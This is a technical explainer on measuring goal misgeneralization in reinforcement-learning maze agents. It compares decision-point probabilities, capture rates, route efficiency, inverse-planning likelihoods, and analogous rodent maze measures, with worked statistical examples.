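If the true share is 0.61, then 100 independent runs on one level give an estimate with a 95% margin of error of about 0.10 in either direction. Halving the margin takes about four times as many runs. If the agent always takes its most probable action, every run on the same level will be identical, so repetition doesn't help. The experimenter can then learn only which branch the agent prefers on each level, and has to vary the levels to find out how the preference changes.

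## Measuring the whole trajectory

With a full episode instead of a single decision point, an experimenter can record which target the agent reached, compare its route with the shortest one, or calculate how probable the route would be for an agent pursuing each candidate goal. Each method requires more assumptions about the agent than the one before it.

### Which target the agent reaches

The capture rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches a given target. When a maze contains two rival objects, the experimenter can also record which one the agent reaches first. Neither measure requires access to the network.

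In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) used the first-reached measure to repeat the test with coloured objects on a much larger scale. They shrank the maze to 5×5 squares, and each episode ended when the agent reached one object, reached the other, or ran out of time after 500 steps. The smaller maze cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

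They tested each agent on the same 1,000 unseen levels. With that many levels, a share near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Mini and colleagues' capture rate of 71.4% has a margin of about 1.2 points. These margins account only for random variation in the levels and the sampled actions. A second training run could produce an agent with a different preference.

### Captures by accident

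An agent can reach a target it is not pursuing if the target happens to lie on its path. To estimate how often this happens, the experimenter hides the target from the agent and counts how often the agent touches it anyway. This rate is the invisible-target baseline.

Langosco and colleagues used such a baseline in CoinRun. It also allows a rough correction. Suppose the agent pursues the coin in a share p of episodes and then gets it with probability s. In the other episodes, it ignores the coin and touches it by accident with probability b. The capture rate c is then

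c = p × s + (1 − p) × b

and so

p = (c − b) / (s − b)

Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun agent had a raw capture rate, c, of 0.5913. If their crude script's rate of 0.5550 is the right baseline and pursuit always succeeds, p is about 0.08, so the agent would have pursued the coin in only about 8% of episodes. Even that may be too high, because the trained agent is better than the script at staying alive. Measuring the baseline on the same agent with the coin hidden avoids this problem.

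With two targets, accidental captures also limit how strong a preference can look. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put a visible yellow line and an invisible object in their 5×5 maze. The agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time. An agent that pursued only the line would therefore reach it first in about 80% of runs, so they counted 80% as a full preference. If accidents are equally common in both directions, the scale runs from 20% to 80%, and an object reached first in 65% of runs is three quarters of the way up that scale.

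The 20% figure is specific to that set of levels and to the route the tested agent tended to take. Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed all dead ends from the mazes so that neither object could block the only way to the other. A maze without dead ends must contain loops, so an agent may pass the unwanted object on one route and miss it on another.

In a maze without loops, the experimenter can work out the baseline for a direct walk from the layout alone, because the agent touches the other target only if it lies on the single shortest route. Mini and colleagues had discarded mazes where the cheese lay on the route to the corner, so in the mazes they kept, an agent heading for the corner could touch the cheese by accident only by wandering off that route.

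Hiding a target can also change the agent's behaviour. If the level's only coin is hidden, the agent receives a picture with no coin, which it may never have seen in training. In the 5×5 test, the agent could still see the object it had learned to reach, so the picture was more like those in training.

### Checking competence by episode length

An agent that moves at random in a small maze will usually reach one of the objects before time runs out. Over many levels, it will reach each object first about half the time. A skilled agent with no preference between the objects would do the same, so how often each object is reached first does not distinguish the two agents.

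Episode length can distinguish an indifferent agent from one that navigates poorly. In the 5×5 maze, a trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object and a random agent took 96. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore plotted each agent's preference against its mean episode length. An agent with a first-reached share of 50% navigates well and is indifferent if its mean is 4 steps, but it probably navigates poorly if its mean is near 100.

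The mean can be misleading when an agent does well on some levels and gets stuck on others. If it takes 4 steps on 60% of levels and times out at 500 on the rest, its mean is about 202 steps, twice a random agent's, while its median is 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they rarely saw this. Reporting the share of timeouts next to the mean reveals such cases.

The check has to use the same levels as the preference test, because an agent can navigate competently with one pair of objects and fail to with another. One of the tested agents did worse than random movement when the test objects had certain colours. Step counts also depend on the size of the maze, so the figures of 4 and 96 steps are not a standard for other studies. In mazes of varying size, it is better to compare the length of each route with that of the shortest one available.

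### Comparing the route with the shortest one

Vallianatou, Alonso and colleagues (2021) used this comparison for the same purpose with real mice. In *Learning-Induced Shifts in Mice Navigational Strategies*, they trained mice to find food in a maze of 24 junctions linked by 30 gangways, then divided the length of each mouse's path by the length of the shortest path. A direct walk scores 1, and they estimated that a random walk would score about 4. The mice improved from about 3 to between 1.5 and 2.

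In a grid maze, every move changes the step distance to the target by exactly one, so each move away from the target must be offset by a move towards it. The path is therefore longer than the shortest path by twice the number of moves away. Steps spent standing still or pushing against a wall lengthen the episode but not the path, so they need a separate count.

The experimenter should calculate the ratio for every candidate goal. Take the maze from the previous section, where the cheese is four moves from the start and the corner five:

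```
# # # K
# # # .
S . D .
# # . #
# # C #
```

Suppose only the cheese ends the episode, and the agent takes a shortest path to the corner before walking to the cheese. Its ratio for the corner is 1. It makes ten moves in total, so its ratio for the cheese is 2.5, which on its own would look like inefficient cheese-seeking.

Vallianatou and colleagues also measured how far the mouse was from the shortest path at each moment. This distinguishes many small errors from one long detour, even when both add the same number of moves. Their maze had loops, so several paths could be equally short. To find them all, they recomputed the shortest path many times, slightly and randomly changing the lengths of the gangways each time. They treated every junction on any of these paths as part of the best route.

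As a control, they shuffled the food locations among trials and recalculated the measures as if each mouse had been looking for the new location. They gave a ratio of 10 to any path that never touched the new location. A maze experimenter can do the same with cheese positions. If the agent's routes are no more efficient for the real positions than for the shuffled ones, the cheese is probably not guiding them. The ratio of 10 is arbitrary, so it is worth reporting how many paths received it.

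An agent can have a goal and still take an inefficient path. Vallianatou and colleagues reproduced the mice's behaviour with a simulation that combined random walking with direct runs to the food from a limited distance. The random part shrank with training but never disappeared. A mouse that walked 1.5 times the shortest distance could therefore have been pursuing the food for only the last part of its path.

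### The geometric mean of action probabilities

An experimenter with access to the network can assess a route without waiting for the agent to take it. Mini and colleagues put the mouse on each square of the route in turn, read off the policy's probability of making the next move on the route, and multiplied these probabilities. The product is the probability that the agent walks the whole route without a stray action.

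Joint probabilities shrink as routes get longer, which makes near and far targets hard to compare. Mini and colleagues therefore took the geometric mean of the step probabilities, which for a route of n steps is the nth root of their product, and called it the normalized path probability. If every step has probability 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.9 for a route of any length.

They calculated it for the route from the start to each open square and coloured the square by its value. For the unedited network, the values were higher near the path from the bottom left to the top right. They then used the same measure to test how well they could redirect the agent by editing the network's internal signals. In 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one signal channel and 0.695 when they edited eleven. On a 20-step route, that increase makes a direct walk about four times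 as probable.

The geometric mean can also conceal the one step that matters. Suppose a route to the cheese has nine steps with probability 0.99 and one fork where the policy turns towards the cheese with probability 0.10. The joint probability is

0.99⁹ × 0.10 ≈ 0.09

and its tenth root is about 0.79. A reader who saw only 0.79 would think that the agent usually goes to the cheese, when it turns the other way nine times out of ten. Adding 20 more corridor steps at 0.99 raises the geometric mean to 0.92, although the joint probability falls to 0.07.

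The joint probability also has a weakness, because it counts only walks with no pause or wrong move. A policy that moves forward with probability 0.787 at each of ten steps, and otherwise stands still, also has a joint probability of 0.09, with a geometric mean of 0.79, but given enough time it always reaches the cheese. The lowest step probability on the route distinguishes the two policies, since it is 0.10 for the policy with the fork and 0.787 for the one that pauses.

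A policy without memory allows a more direct solution. Let h(s) be the probability that an agent starting at square s reaches the cheese before the corner. It is 1 at the cheese and 0 at the corner. Everywhere else, it is the average of h over the squares where the agent might be after its next action, weighted by the action probabilities. Solving these equations gives the capture probability with unlimited time, including all detours and pauses. The calculation needs one run of the network per open square, the same runs used to make an arrow plot.

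### How probable the route is under each goal

The measures so far describe what the agent does, and the experimenter decides which goal that suggests. Likelihood methods turn this judgment into a calculation. The observer assumes a model of how an agent with each goal would move, then uses it to infer the goal from the route. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used it to model how people guess the destination of a figure moving through a simple maze.

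The model has to allow for mistakes, or one stray step would rule out the true goal. A common choice makes better actions more probable without making them certain. In the version in *Showing versus Doing* (2026), an agent with reward function R takes action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a) / λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / λ)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts optimally, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The agent almost always takes the best action when λ is close to zero and moves nearly at random when λ is very large. The probability of the whole path is the product of its action probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal after seeing the path is proportional to this product times the probability the observer gave the goal beforehand.

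To simplify the arithmetic, suppose an agent takes the move on the shortest route to its goal with probability 0.9 and each of the other four actions with probability 0.025. In the maze above, it walks right, right, down, down and reaches the cheese. The observer initially considers the cheese and the corner equally probable goals.

| Move | Probability if the goal is the cheese | Probability if the goal is the corner | Ratio | Updated probability of the cheese goal |
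|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Down | 0.9 | 0.025 | 36 | 0.973 |
| Down | 0.9 | 0.025 | 36 | 0.9992 |

The two moves to the right don't help distinguish the two kinds of agent, because both would make them. All the evidence comes from the move at the fork and the moves after it.

The last row is suspect, though, because the model assumes that a corner-seeking agent would try to turn back as soon as it entered the wrong branch, and so counts each further step down as new evidence. Real policies may keep walking once they are in a corridor. If both kinds of agent were equally likely to continue forward, the last move would have a ratio of 1 and the posterior probability would stay at 0.973. With ten more corridor steps, the model would multiply the odds by 36 ten more times, even though the agent had turned only once. It is safer to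 count each fork once and gather more evidence from other mazes.

Combining mazes causes a different problem if the agent's goal varies between them. Suppose it takes the cheese branch in 71 of 100 mazes and the corner branch in 29, and the observer counts only the step at each fork. The odds in favour of the cheese goal are then 36 to the power of 42, or more than 10⁶⁵ to 1. This near-certainty is misleading because neither goal explains the agent's behaviour well. The calculation compares only those two goals and leaves out the possibility that the agent pursues the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. A model that estimates the share of mazes in which the agent pursues each goal would put the cheese's share close to 71%.

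#### Comparing the costs of plans

Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner developed a version for automated planning that does not need a probability for every step. For each goal, the observer finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed moves and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between their costs, Δ, determines how probable the observations are:

P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

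The constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers shorter plans. Suppose the agent in the example maze has just taken its first step down from D. A route to the corner takes seven moves with this step and five without it, so Δ is 2. With β equal to 1, the probability of the step under the corner goal is 0.12. Its probability under the cheese goal is 1, because every route to the cheese includes it. The observer's belief in the cheese goal therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.89.

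Before the fork, every route to either target includes the observed moves, so both probabilities are 1 and the observer learns nothing, as in the step-by-step model. Each further step into the branch raises Δ by 2, so this method also counts a long corridor as growing evidence.

*Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) uses goal recognition to guide a planner's search. It estimates the probability of a goal from a sample of complete plans. It adds up the weights of the sampled plans that begin with the observed moves and reach the goal, then divides by the total weight of all sampled trajectories that begin with those moves.

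#### The maximum-entropy model

The maximum-entropy model assigns a probability to the whole path at once. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives it as

P(path | R) = exp(R(path)) / Z

where R(path) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths from the start. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the model as a response to the fact that infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour. The model matches what the observer has seen and is otherwise as random as possible.

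Leaving out Z would favour goals that almost any behaviour satisfies. Suppose there are eight possible paths. Goal A gives a reward of 2 to the observed path and nothing to the others, while goal B gives 2 to all eight. Both goals give the observed path the same reward, but its probability is about 0.51 under A and 0.125 under B, because an agent with goal B is equally likely to take any of the eight paths. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) makes the same point about Z, but describes Z as difficult to estimate and trains a separate model to infer the goal directly. In a small maze, the experimenter can calculate Z exactly.

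### The agents-and-devices test

All these methods assume that the agent has one of the listed goals. If it is lost, they will still select the goal that fits best, even if the fit is poor. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, add the possibility that it has no goal. They call a system a "device" if the observer describes it by how it maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" if the observer describes it by what it optimizes. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from behaviour alone.

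Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this test. They average the probability of a trajectory over all candidate goals to get p(agent), and over all candidate devices to get p(device). A policy misgeneralizes if its reward in the new conditions is low and p(agent) is higher on average than p(device).

The researchers tested the definition on a 20×20 grid, where every accessible square was a candidate goal with equal prior probability. The modelled agent acted randomly a fraction ε of the time and otherwise took the best action. The researchers averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so they did not have to guess how error-prone the agent was. Each device chose its moves based only on the type of square in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal). Devices also made random moves at a rate ε, which the researchers averaged out in the same way.

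They then generated four types of trajectory by script:

- **In-distribution:** the shortest path from a random start to a goal in its usual place.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the shortest path to the usual place when the goal has moved.
- **Capability failure:** 50 random moves from a random start. If the trajectory crosses the one path that the policy has memorized, it follows that path to the goal.
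- **Robust:** the shortest path to the goal wherever it is.

The table gives negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable trajectory.

| Trajectory | −log p(agent) | −log p(device) | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

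The test separated the capability failure from the rest. The device description of that trajectory was about 14 times as probable as the agent description, a much smaller margin than for the misgeneralizing trajectory, where the agent description was millions of times as probable. The last column does not separate goal misgeneralization from robust behaviour, since both are directed at a goal. To tell them apart, the observer needs the reward or the probabilities of the individual goals.

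The researchers wrote the trajectories themselves, so the experiment shows that the formula works on clear cases but doesn't show how it would classify a trained network. Random wandering is easy to recognize as incompetence. It would be harder to recognize in an agent that walked efficiently into a dead end and stayed there, because the dead end is also a candidate goal and the test would probably count the trajectory as goal-directed. Repeating the test from other start squares would show whether the agent keeps ending up in the same place.

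Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has limited practical use. Choosing a sensible prior over goals is generally hard, and the calculation soon becomes intractable in large, complex environments. A 20×20 grid has at most 400 squares to consider as goals, but almost 160,000 goals of the form "first this square, then that one". Behavioural studies are also getting bigger. Brown and Young tested agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 new environments each, so a study of that size would require more than 25,000 calculations. Langosco and colleagues also say that the division into agents and devices does not suit systems with several agents.

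The definition specifies what counts as goal-directed but not what counts as low reward, another gap that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. A common reference point is the reward of an agent that acts at random, but Marklund and colleagues consider it unsuitable for their purpose because its meaning varies between environments. In the 5×5 maze, for example, a random agent usually reaches an object. A maze study can avoid some of this ambiguity by reporting the agent's reward alongside the random agent's reward and the best possible reward.

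### When an agent gets stuck

A recent case study shows why an agent's competence needs checking before naming its goal. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the squares around it. The agent consistently solved the training level, where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place, but it got stuck when the goal and the lava moved. Marton presents this as goal misgeneralization, as does *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), where the case study first appeared.

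The reported behaviour fits a capability failure better. The tree had learned to follow the wall by keeping an empty square on the agent's left, and not to step into lava, but it had not learned to go around lava. The case study identifies no other target that the agent reliably reached in the changed levels. Langosco and colleagues count getting stuck as a capability failure, and the definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise requires the agent to remain robustly capable in the new conditions. The tree's rule also resembles a device more than an agent, since it links what is next to the agent directly to a move.

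Marton then retrained the tree on levels with random goal and lava positions, and the new policy solved them. This shows that a tree can learn the task, but not that the original policy already had the necessary skills.

An episode recorded as "stuck" could still reflect a wrong goal if the agent had walked to the old goal square in the corner and stopped there. Counting where the agent stopped would show whether this happened. Moving only the goal would not be enough to show that the agent was seeking the corner, because it could get there by following its usual wall. The experimenter would also have to move the start square and the lava, leaving a clear route to the corner, and check whether the agent still got there.

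## Why the two measures disagree and which to use

An agent can turn towards the cheese in most mazes and reach it in only a few, or turn away from it in most mazes and still reach it in more than half. Both results make sense once the capture rate is split into parts. Let t be the share of episodes in which the agent first enters the cheese branch at the fork. Follow-through, f, is the share of those episodes in which it goes on to reach the cheese. Recovery, r, is the share of the other episodes, in which it first turned away, that end at the cheese anyway. Then

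capture rate = t × f + (1 − t) × r

The equation holds for any policy as long as every episode reaches the fork, because it only sorts the captures by the branch the agent entered first. If only 90% of episodes reach the fork, the right-hand side has to be multiplied by 0.9. The decision-point measure estimates only t.

### Two worked examples

Suppose an agent turns towards the cheese with probability 0.7. After the turn, it has a 0.97 chance at each step of staying on course, and any lapse ends the attempt. It never recovers after turning away. The capture rate then depends on how far the cheese is from the turn:

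5 steps: 0.7 × 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.60

30 steps: 0.7 × 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.28

An experimenter who counted only captures would conclude that distant cheese attracts the agent less, even though the agent made the same choice at the fork in both mazes.

A second agent turns towards the cheese with probability 0.3, always reaches it after doing so, and recovers in 40% of the episodes in which it turned away:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

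The policy's 58% capture rate suggests a mild preference for the cheese, but its behaviour at the fork shows a clear preference for the corner. A policy that turned towards the cheese 80% of the time, with a follow-through of 0.725, would have the same capture rate. Inferring the choice at the fork from the capture rate therefore requires the other two numbers.

Recovery can have several causes. The agent may have entered the corner branch through a stray action and corrected it. It may have visited the corner before fetching the cheese, which is possible when only the cheese ends the episode. Or its preference may have changed inside the branch. The square where the agent turned round helps to tell these apart, since it usually turns back within a step or two of the fork after a stray action, and at the corner after a visit.

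Recorded paths are enough to estimate all three numbers, but f and r each use only some of the episodes. If the policy turns towards the cheese in 30 of 100 episodes, a follow-through of 0.9 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The experimenter should also pool the episodes before calculating f, instead of averaging f over mazes. Suppose t and f are both 0.9 in one maze and both 0.1 in another, with no recovery. The true capture rate across both mazes is 41%, but multiplying the average t by the average f gives 25%. This error is likely because nearby cheese may be both more attractive and easier to reach.

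### When a longer walk lowers the capture rate

Peli Grietzer warns that an effect of step distance on captures could be an artefact of this kind, so his team measured the probability of the first move towards the cheese in its hand-edited mazes. Longer walks reliably lowered that probability. Poor follow-through cannot explain this, because the agent has not yet started the walk. In one pair of edited mazes published by Mini and colleagues, the policy was far less likely to pursue the cheese when the walk was longer. However, the edited mazes are hand-made examples, and Grietzer calls the team's experience with them extensive but not rigorous.

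The main regression predicts whether the agent gets the cheese, so a feature could matter in it by changing the turn, the follow-through or the recovery. In the first worked example, the log-odds of capture fall from 0.41 at 5 steps to −0.94 at 30. A logistic regression, which models the log-odds as a weighted sum of features, would give step distance a weight of about −0.05 per step, even though the choice never changed. The coefficients therefore show which features predict reaching the cheese, while the evidence that step distance affects the choice itself comes from the maze edits.

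The size of the artefact depends on what happens after a lapse. Suppose the agent moves forward with probability 0.97 at every corridor square, steps back with probability 0.03, and chooses again whenever it returns to the fork. If it has a 0.7 chance of choosing the cheese and enough time, it reaches the cheese in about 70% of episodes, whether the walk is 5 steps or 30. The artefact appears only when the agent doesn't recover from a lapse or runs out of time. According to the student project mentioned earlier, the mouse controlled by the 5×5 network very rarely gets stuck in an unexpected place, so the artefact is probably smaller for this mouse than in the first example.

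An easy check is to run the same regression on the first branch the policy enters, which the saved paths already show. If step distance predicts that branch about as well as it predicts capture, follow-through is not producing the effect.

Comparing this network's 71.4% capture rate with its median cheese-ward probability of 0.81 at the fork would not reliably estimate follow-through, because the two figures come from different sets of mazes. The mean probability could also be much lower than the median if a minority of mazes had very low probabilities.

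### Averages that hide the fork

Mini and colleagues overwrote eleven of the network's channels, internal signals that appear to track the cheese. The effect looked much larger at the forks than in an average over all squares. As a control, they replaced the channels' values with those from another maze with the cheese in the same place, which should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged if the channels carry only the cheese's location.

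| Measurement | Other maze's cheese elsewhere | Other maze's cheese in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable action changed, at the decision points of 200 mazes | 40% | 11% |
| Average change in action probabilities, over all open squares of 30 mazes | 1.26% | 0.88% |
| The same average, after swapping eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.54% | 0.60% |

Moving the cheese produced a change at the decision points 3.6 times as often as in the control, but the average change over all squares was only 1.4 times as large. Mini and colleagues point out that the average does not show whether a change consists of many small adjustments or a few large ones at pivotal squares.

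Suppose a maze has 100 open squares and both swaps shift the probabilities by 0.5 percentage points at each square, except that the swap with the cheese elsewhere shifts them by 40 points at the fork. That swap's average shift is about 0.9 points, and the other's is 0.5. The larger shift at the fork could reverse the agent's route, but it raises the average by less than half a point.

Dilution may not explain the whole contrast, because the samples and statistics also differ. One result counts how often the top action changed in 200 mazes, and the other averages the size of the changes in probability in 30 mazes. If two actions are competing, a fall in the top action's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 changes which action is on top, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 does not. A clean comparison would calculate both statistics in the same mazes, at the forks and over all squares.

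The average over all squares measures how much an edit disturbs the policy in general. Even with the cheese in the same place, swapping the eleven selected channels changed the probabilities more than swapping random channels did. The selected channels may carry information besides the cheese's location, or they may have more influence on the actions.

### Good moves and failed episodes

Local and whole-trajectory measures also disagree for agents built on language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes drawn in text. Their local measure was per-action accuracy, the share of moves that lay on a shortest route. They also recorded whether the agent reached the goal in time.

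The two measures can move in opposite directions. In one test, the grid had two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key. Per-action accuracy was higher with the key than in an identical grid without it (76.0% vs. 74.3%), but the success rate was lower (71.4% vs. 75.5%). The team generated 100 pairs of runs, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

Suppose the goal is 12 moves away, the limit is 30 moves, and every wrong move takes the agent one square back. If one run makes 12 correct moves out of 12 and another makes 15 out of 30, the average accuracy is 75%, but only the first run reaches the goal. If two runs each make 21 correct moves out of 30, the average accuracy is 70% and both reach it.

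Neither measure could detect the agent's clearest bias. It took the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent indifferent between the paths would have taken it in about half. Both paths were optimal, so choosing the one with the key did not lower its accuracy. Researchers can find this kind of preference only by recording which branch the agent enters.

In another test where the key was useless, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs. This may understate how strongly the key attracted the agent, because 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. But the 75% should be compared with a baseline, since some non-optimal moves would lead towards the key by chance. Many of the others came from runs in which the agent picked up the key. Non-optimal moves were also rare, since accuracy was 97.2%.

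The study also gives a reason to doubt the first worked example's assumption that the chance of staying on course is constant. Per-action accuracy fell steadily as the distance to the goal rose towards 20 steps, although grid size and wall density accounted for most of this fall in smaller grids. If a maze policy behaves similarly, most lapses on a long walk will happen near the start, close to the fork.

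Time limits also affect the capture rate. In their main tests, Arghal and colleagues stopped each run after 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, to filter out runs in which the agent went back and forth. On a 12-move route, this leaves 6 spare moves, enough to take and undo three wrong steps. An agent that walked four squares into the wrong branch could not recover in time. Capture rates from studies with different limits are therefore not directly comparable.

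The decision-point measure is also harder to apply to language models that reason before acting. Once GPT-OSS-20B has finished its reasoning, it gives its chosen action a probability close to 1, even if another run would have ended in a different choice. Arghal and colleagues therefore estimated action probabilities by counting the agent's moves over repeated runs. A tester has to count moves at the fork in the same way to measure such an agent's cheese share.

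### Testing whether priorities change along the way

Arrow plots can suggest that an agent's priorities change along its route, which a measurement at one square cannot show. Repeating the decision-point measurement at successive squares tests this more quantitatively.

In a maze without loops, every square between the fork and the cheese offers the same choice. Moving forward leads to the cheese, and moving back leads to the corner. The experimenter places the mouse on each of these squares in turn and calculates the log-odds of moving forward rather than back. The readings might look like this, with the cheese four steps past the fork:

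| Steps past the fork | Probability of moving towards the cheese | Probability of moving towards the corner | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.25 |

The cheese share at the fork is 0.61, but an agent that always took its most probable action would enter the cheese branch and walk back and forth between the first and second squares without ever reaching the cheese.

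We can interpret such a dip by comparing the policy with an agent that has stable priorities. Suppose this agent assigns a fixed value V to the cheese and W to the corner, and discounts each by a factor γ for every step needed to reach it. It prefers the cheese when Vγᶜ is greater than Wγᵏ, where c and k are the step distances to the cheese and the corner. Every step into the cheese branch lowers c by one and raises k by one, which multiplies the ratio Vγᶜ/Wγᵏ by 1/γ². With γ equal to 0.9, the ratio grows by about 23% per step. Such an agent might make stray moves, but its preference for the cheese would only get stronger along the branch. A repeated fall in the log-odds would therefore be evidence that the policy does not have stable priorities of this kind.

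One dip in one maze could still come from an unusual pattern of walls, so the test needs many mazes. It also needs a control for habits such as continuing in the same direction along a corridor. The experimenter can remove the cheese, repeat the readings and subtract the new log-odds from the original ones. The difference is the cheese's contribution at each square. The average over mazes should include only those with branches of at least a certain length. Otherwise the data for later squares come only from mazes with distant cheese, and a difference between mazes could look like a change along the route.

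The real mice described in the previous section show how much a result can depend on which part of a trial is measured. Vallianatou and colleagues plotted each animal's distance from the shortest path during a trial. With training, the peak got lower and the mice returned to the path sooner. The initial rise did not change significantly, so the mice still wandered at the start of a trial even after learning where the food was. An experimenter who scored only their first turn might have missed most of the learning.

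In the team's simulation, direct runs to the food began, on average, no more than about two junctions away, even late in training. An agent that changes its behaviour along the route may therefore be starting to use its knowledge only near the goal, and may never have preferred another goal.

### Evidence from the water maze

Researchers who study rodent memory have compared measures of this kind on far more animals. In the water maze, a mouse learns to swim to a platform hidden below the surface of cloudy water. In a probe test, the experimenter removes the platform and records where the mouse searches, much as a tester might remove the cheese from a maze.

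Maei, Zaslavsky and colleagues (2009), in *What is the most sensitive measure of water maze probe test performance?*, used more than 1,600 probe tests to simulate experiments of different sizes and counted how often each measure detected a difference between groups of mice. The average distance from the platform's former location consistently did better than the time spent in the correct quarter of the pool, the time spent in a smaller zone, or the number of times the mouse crossed the platform's exact location.

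A follow-up, *Development and validation of a sensitive entropy-based measure for the water maze* (2009), added a measure that combines how far the search strayed from the platform's location with how widely it spread. In one set of simulations, the researchers randomly drew 15 healthy mice and 15 with impaired memory, and repeated this thousands of times.

| Measure | Simulated experiments that detected the difference |
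|---|---|
| Entropy (distance from the target and spread of the search) | 74.4% |
| Average distance from the target | 72.2% |
| Time within 20 cm of the target | 52.4% |
| Time in the correct quarter | 49.5% |
| Crossings of the exact location | 14.2% |

The two best measures use the mouse's exact position throughout the test, while the others record only whether it was inside a certain area. Crossing counts did worst, probably because most of the impaired mice never crossed the location, and a mouse that narrowly missed it scores zero, the same as one that searched the wrong side of the pool. Capture counts have the same weakness when both policies rarely reach the cheese.

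The ranking may not carry over to other settings. All the tests came from one laboratory with one type of pool, and when both groups searched poorly, no measure detected the difference in more than 14% of simulated experiments. A sensitive measure may also reflect the wrong thing, such as a mouse's poor swimming or lack of motivation. The water maze also has no fork and only one trained target. The results favour detailed measurements over yes-or-no counts, but the probability at a fork is a detailed measurement too, so they are not evidence for using whole trajectories instead of decision points.

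The Barnes maze, a second rodent test, gives a reason to record arrival separately from the end of the episode. The animal must find the one hole in a platform that leads to a refuge. *Assessment of spatial learning and memory in the Barnes maze task* reports that after a few trials, animals often go directly to the correct hole, put their heads in and then explore again instead of entering. If the measure is time to entry, they look as if they have forgotten the location, so several laboratories measure only up to the first contact. Similarly, when only the cheese ends the episode, a maze agent can reach the corner and leave again.

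### Choosing and reporting a measure

Most studies should report both measures. *The Impact of Anterior Thalamic Lesions on Active and Passive Spatial Learning*, for example, recorded which corner of a pool each rat approached first and how long it searched near the correct and incorrect corners. For a maze policy, a useful minimum is the cheese share at the fork, the capture rate, the follow-through and recovery rates, and the time limit. If the cheese share and capture rate disagree, the follow-through and recovery rates show where the difference arose.

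The choice of main measure depends on the research question. The experimenter should make it before seeing the results, because an agent like the one in the second worked example seems to prefer the corner on one measure and the cheese on the other.

| Research question | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which target does the policy favour when the routes part? | Cheese share or log-odds at the decision point | Probability of all other actions |
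| Does a longer walk make the policy less likely to choose the cheese? | Probability of the first move at the fork, in edited mazes | Follow-through at each distance |
| How often will the agent actually reach the cheese? | Capture rate | Time limit and accidental captures |
| Why do two policies have different capture rates? | Turn, follow-through and recovery rates | Number of episodes behind each rate |
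| Did an edit to the network change its choice? | Log-odds at the same forks before and after | Average change over all squares |
| Do the agent's priorities change on the way? | Log-odds at successive squares | The same readings with the cheese removed |
| Can the agent still navigate? | Route length relative to the shortest route | Share of episodes that time out |
| Which target does an agent favour if its probabilities are unavailable or uninformative? | First branch entered over repeated runs | Runs that enter neither branch |

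## Finding which features of the layout drive the choice

The network trained with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares goes to the cheese in some mazes but not others. Mini and colleagues used regression to look for layout features that predict the outcome. Most of these features are distances that rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell which ones the policy responds to.

### The sample and the features

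The sample is the same 5,239 levels used to calculate the network's 71.4% capture rate. The researchers started with 10,000 random levels and discarded those without a decision point and those with the cheese inside the 5×5 region. Predicting "cheese" for every level would be right 71.4% of the time, so a useful prediction has to beat that baseline.

Ten of the 11 features are distances. The team measured each of these five distances both in steps and in a straight line:

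- from the cheese to the decision point
- from the cheese to the top-right open square
- from the cheese to the top-right 5×5 region
- from the decision point to the top-right open square
- from the decision point to the top-right 5×5 region

The last feature is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the full 25×25 grid. Peli Grietzer describes it as a minimal version of "close to the top right". The bottom-left corner is in the same place in every picture, whereas the top-right open square differs between levels and takes some computation to find.

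### One feature at a time

The team used logistic regression. If p is the probability that the agent gets the cheese, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

A negative coefficient b means that the agent is less likely to get the cheese when that feature is larger. The team added an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets a coefficient to exactly zero if its feature barely improves the fit. They fitted each model to 80% of the levels, measured its accuracy on the other 20%, and averaged the accuracy over many random splits.

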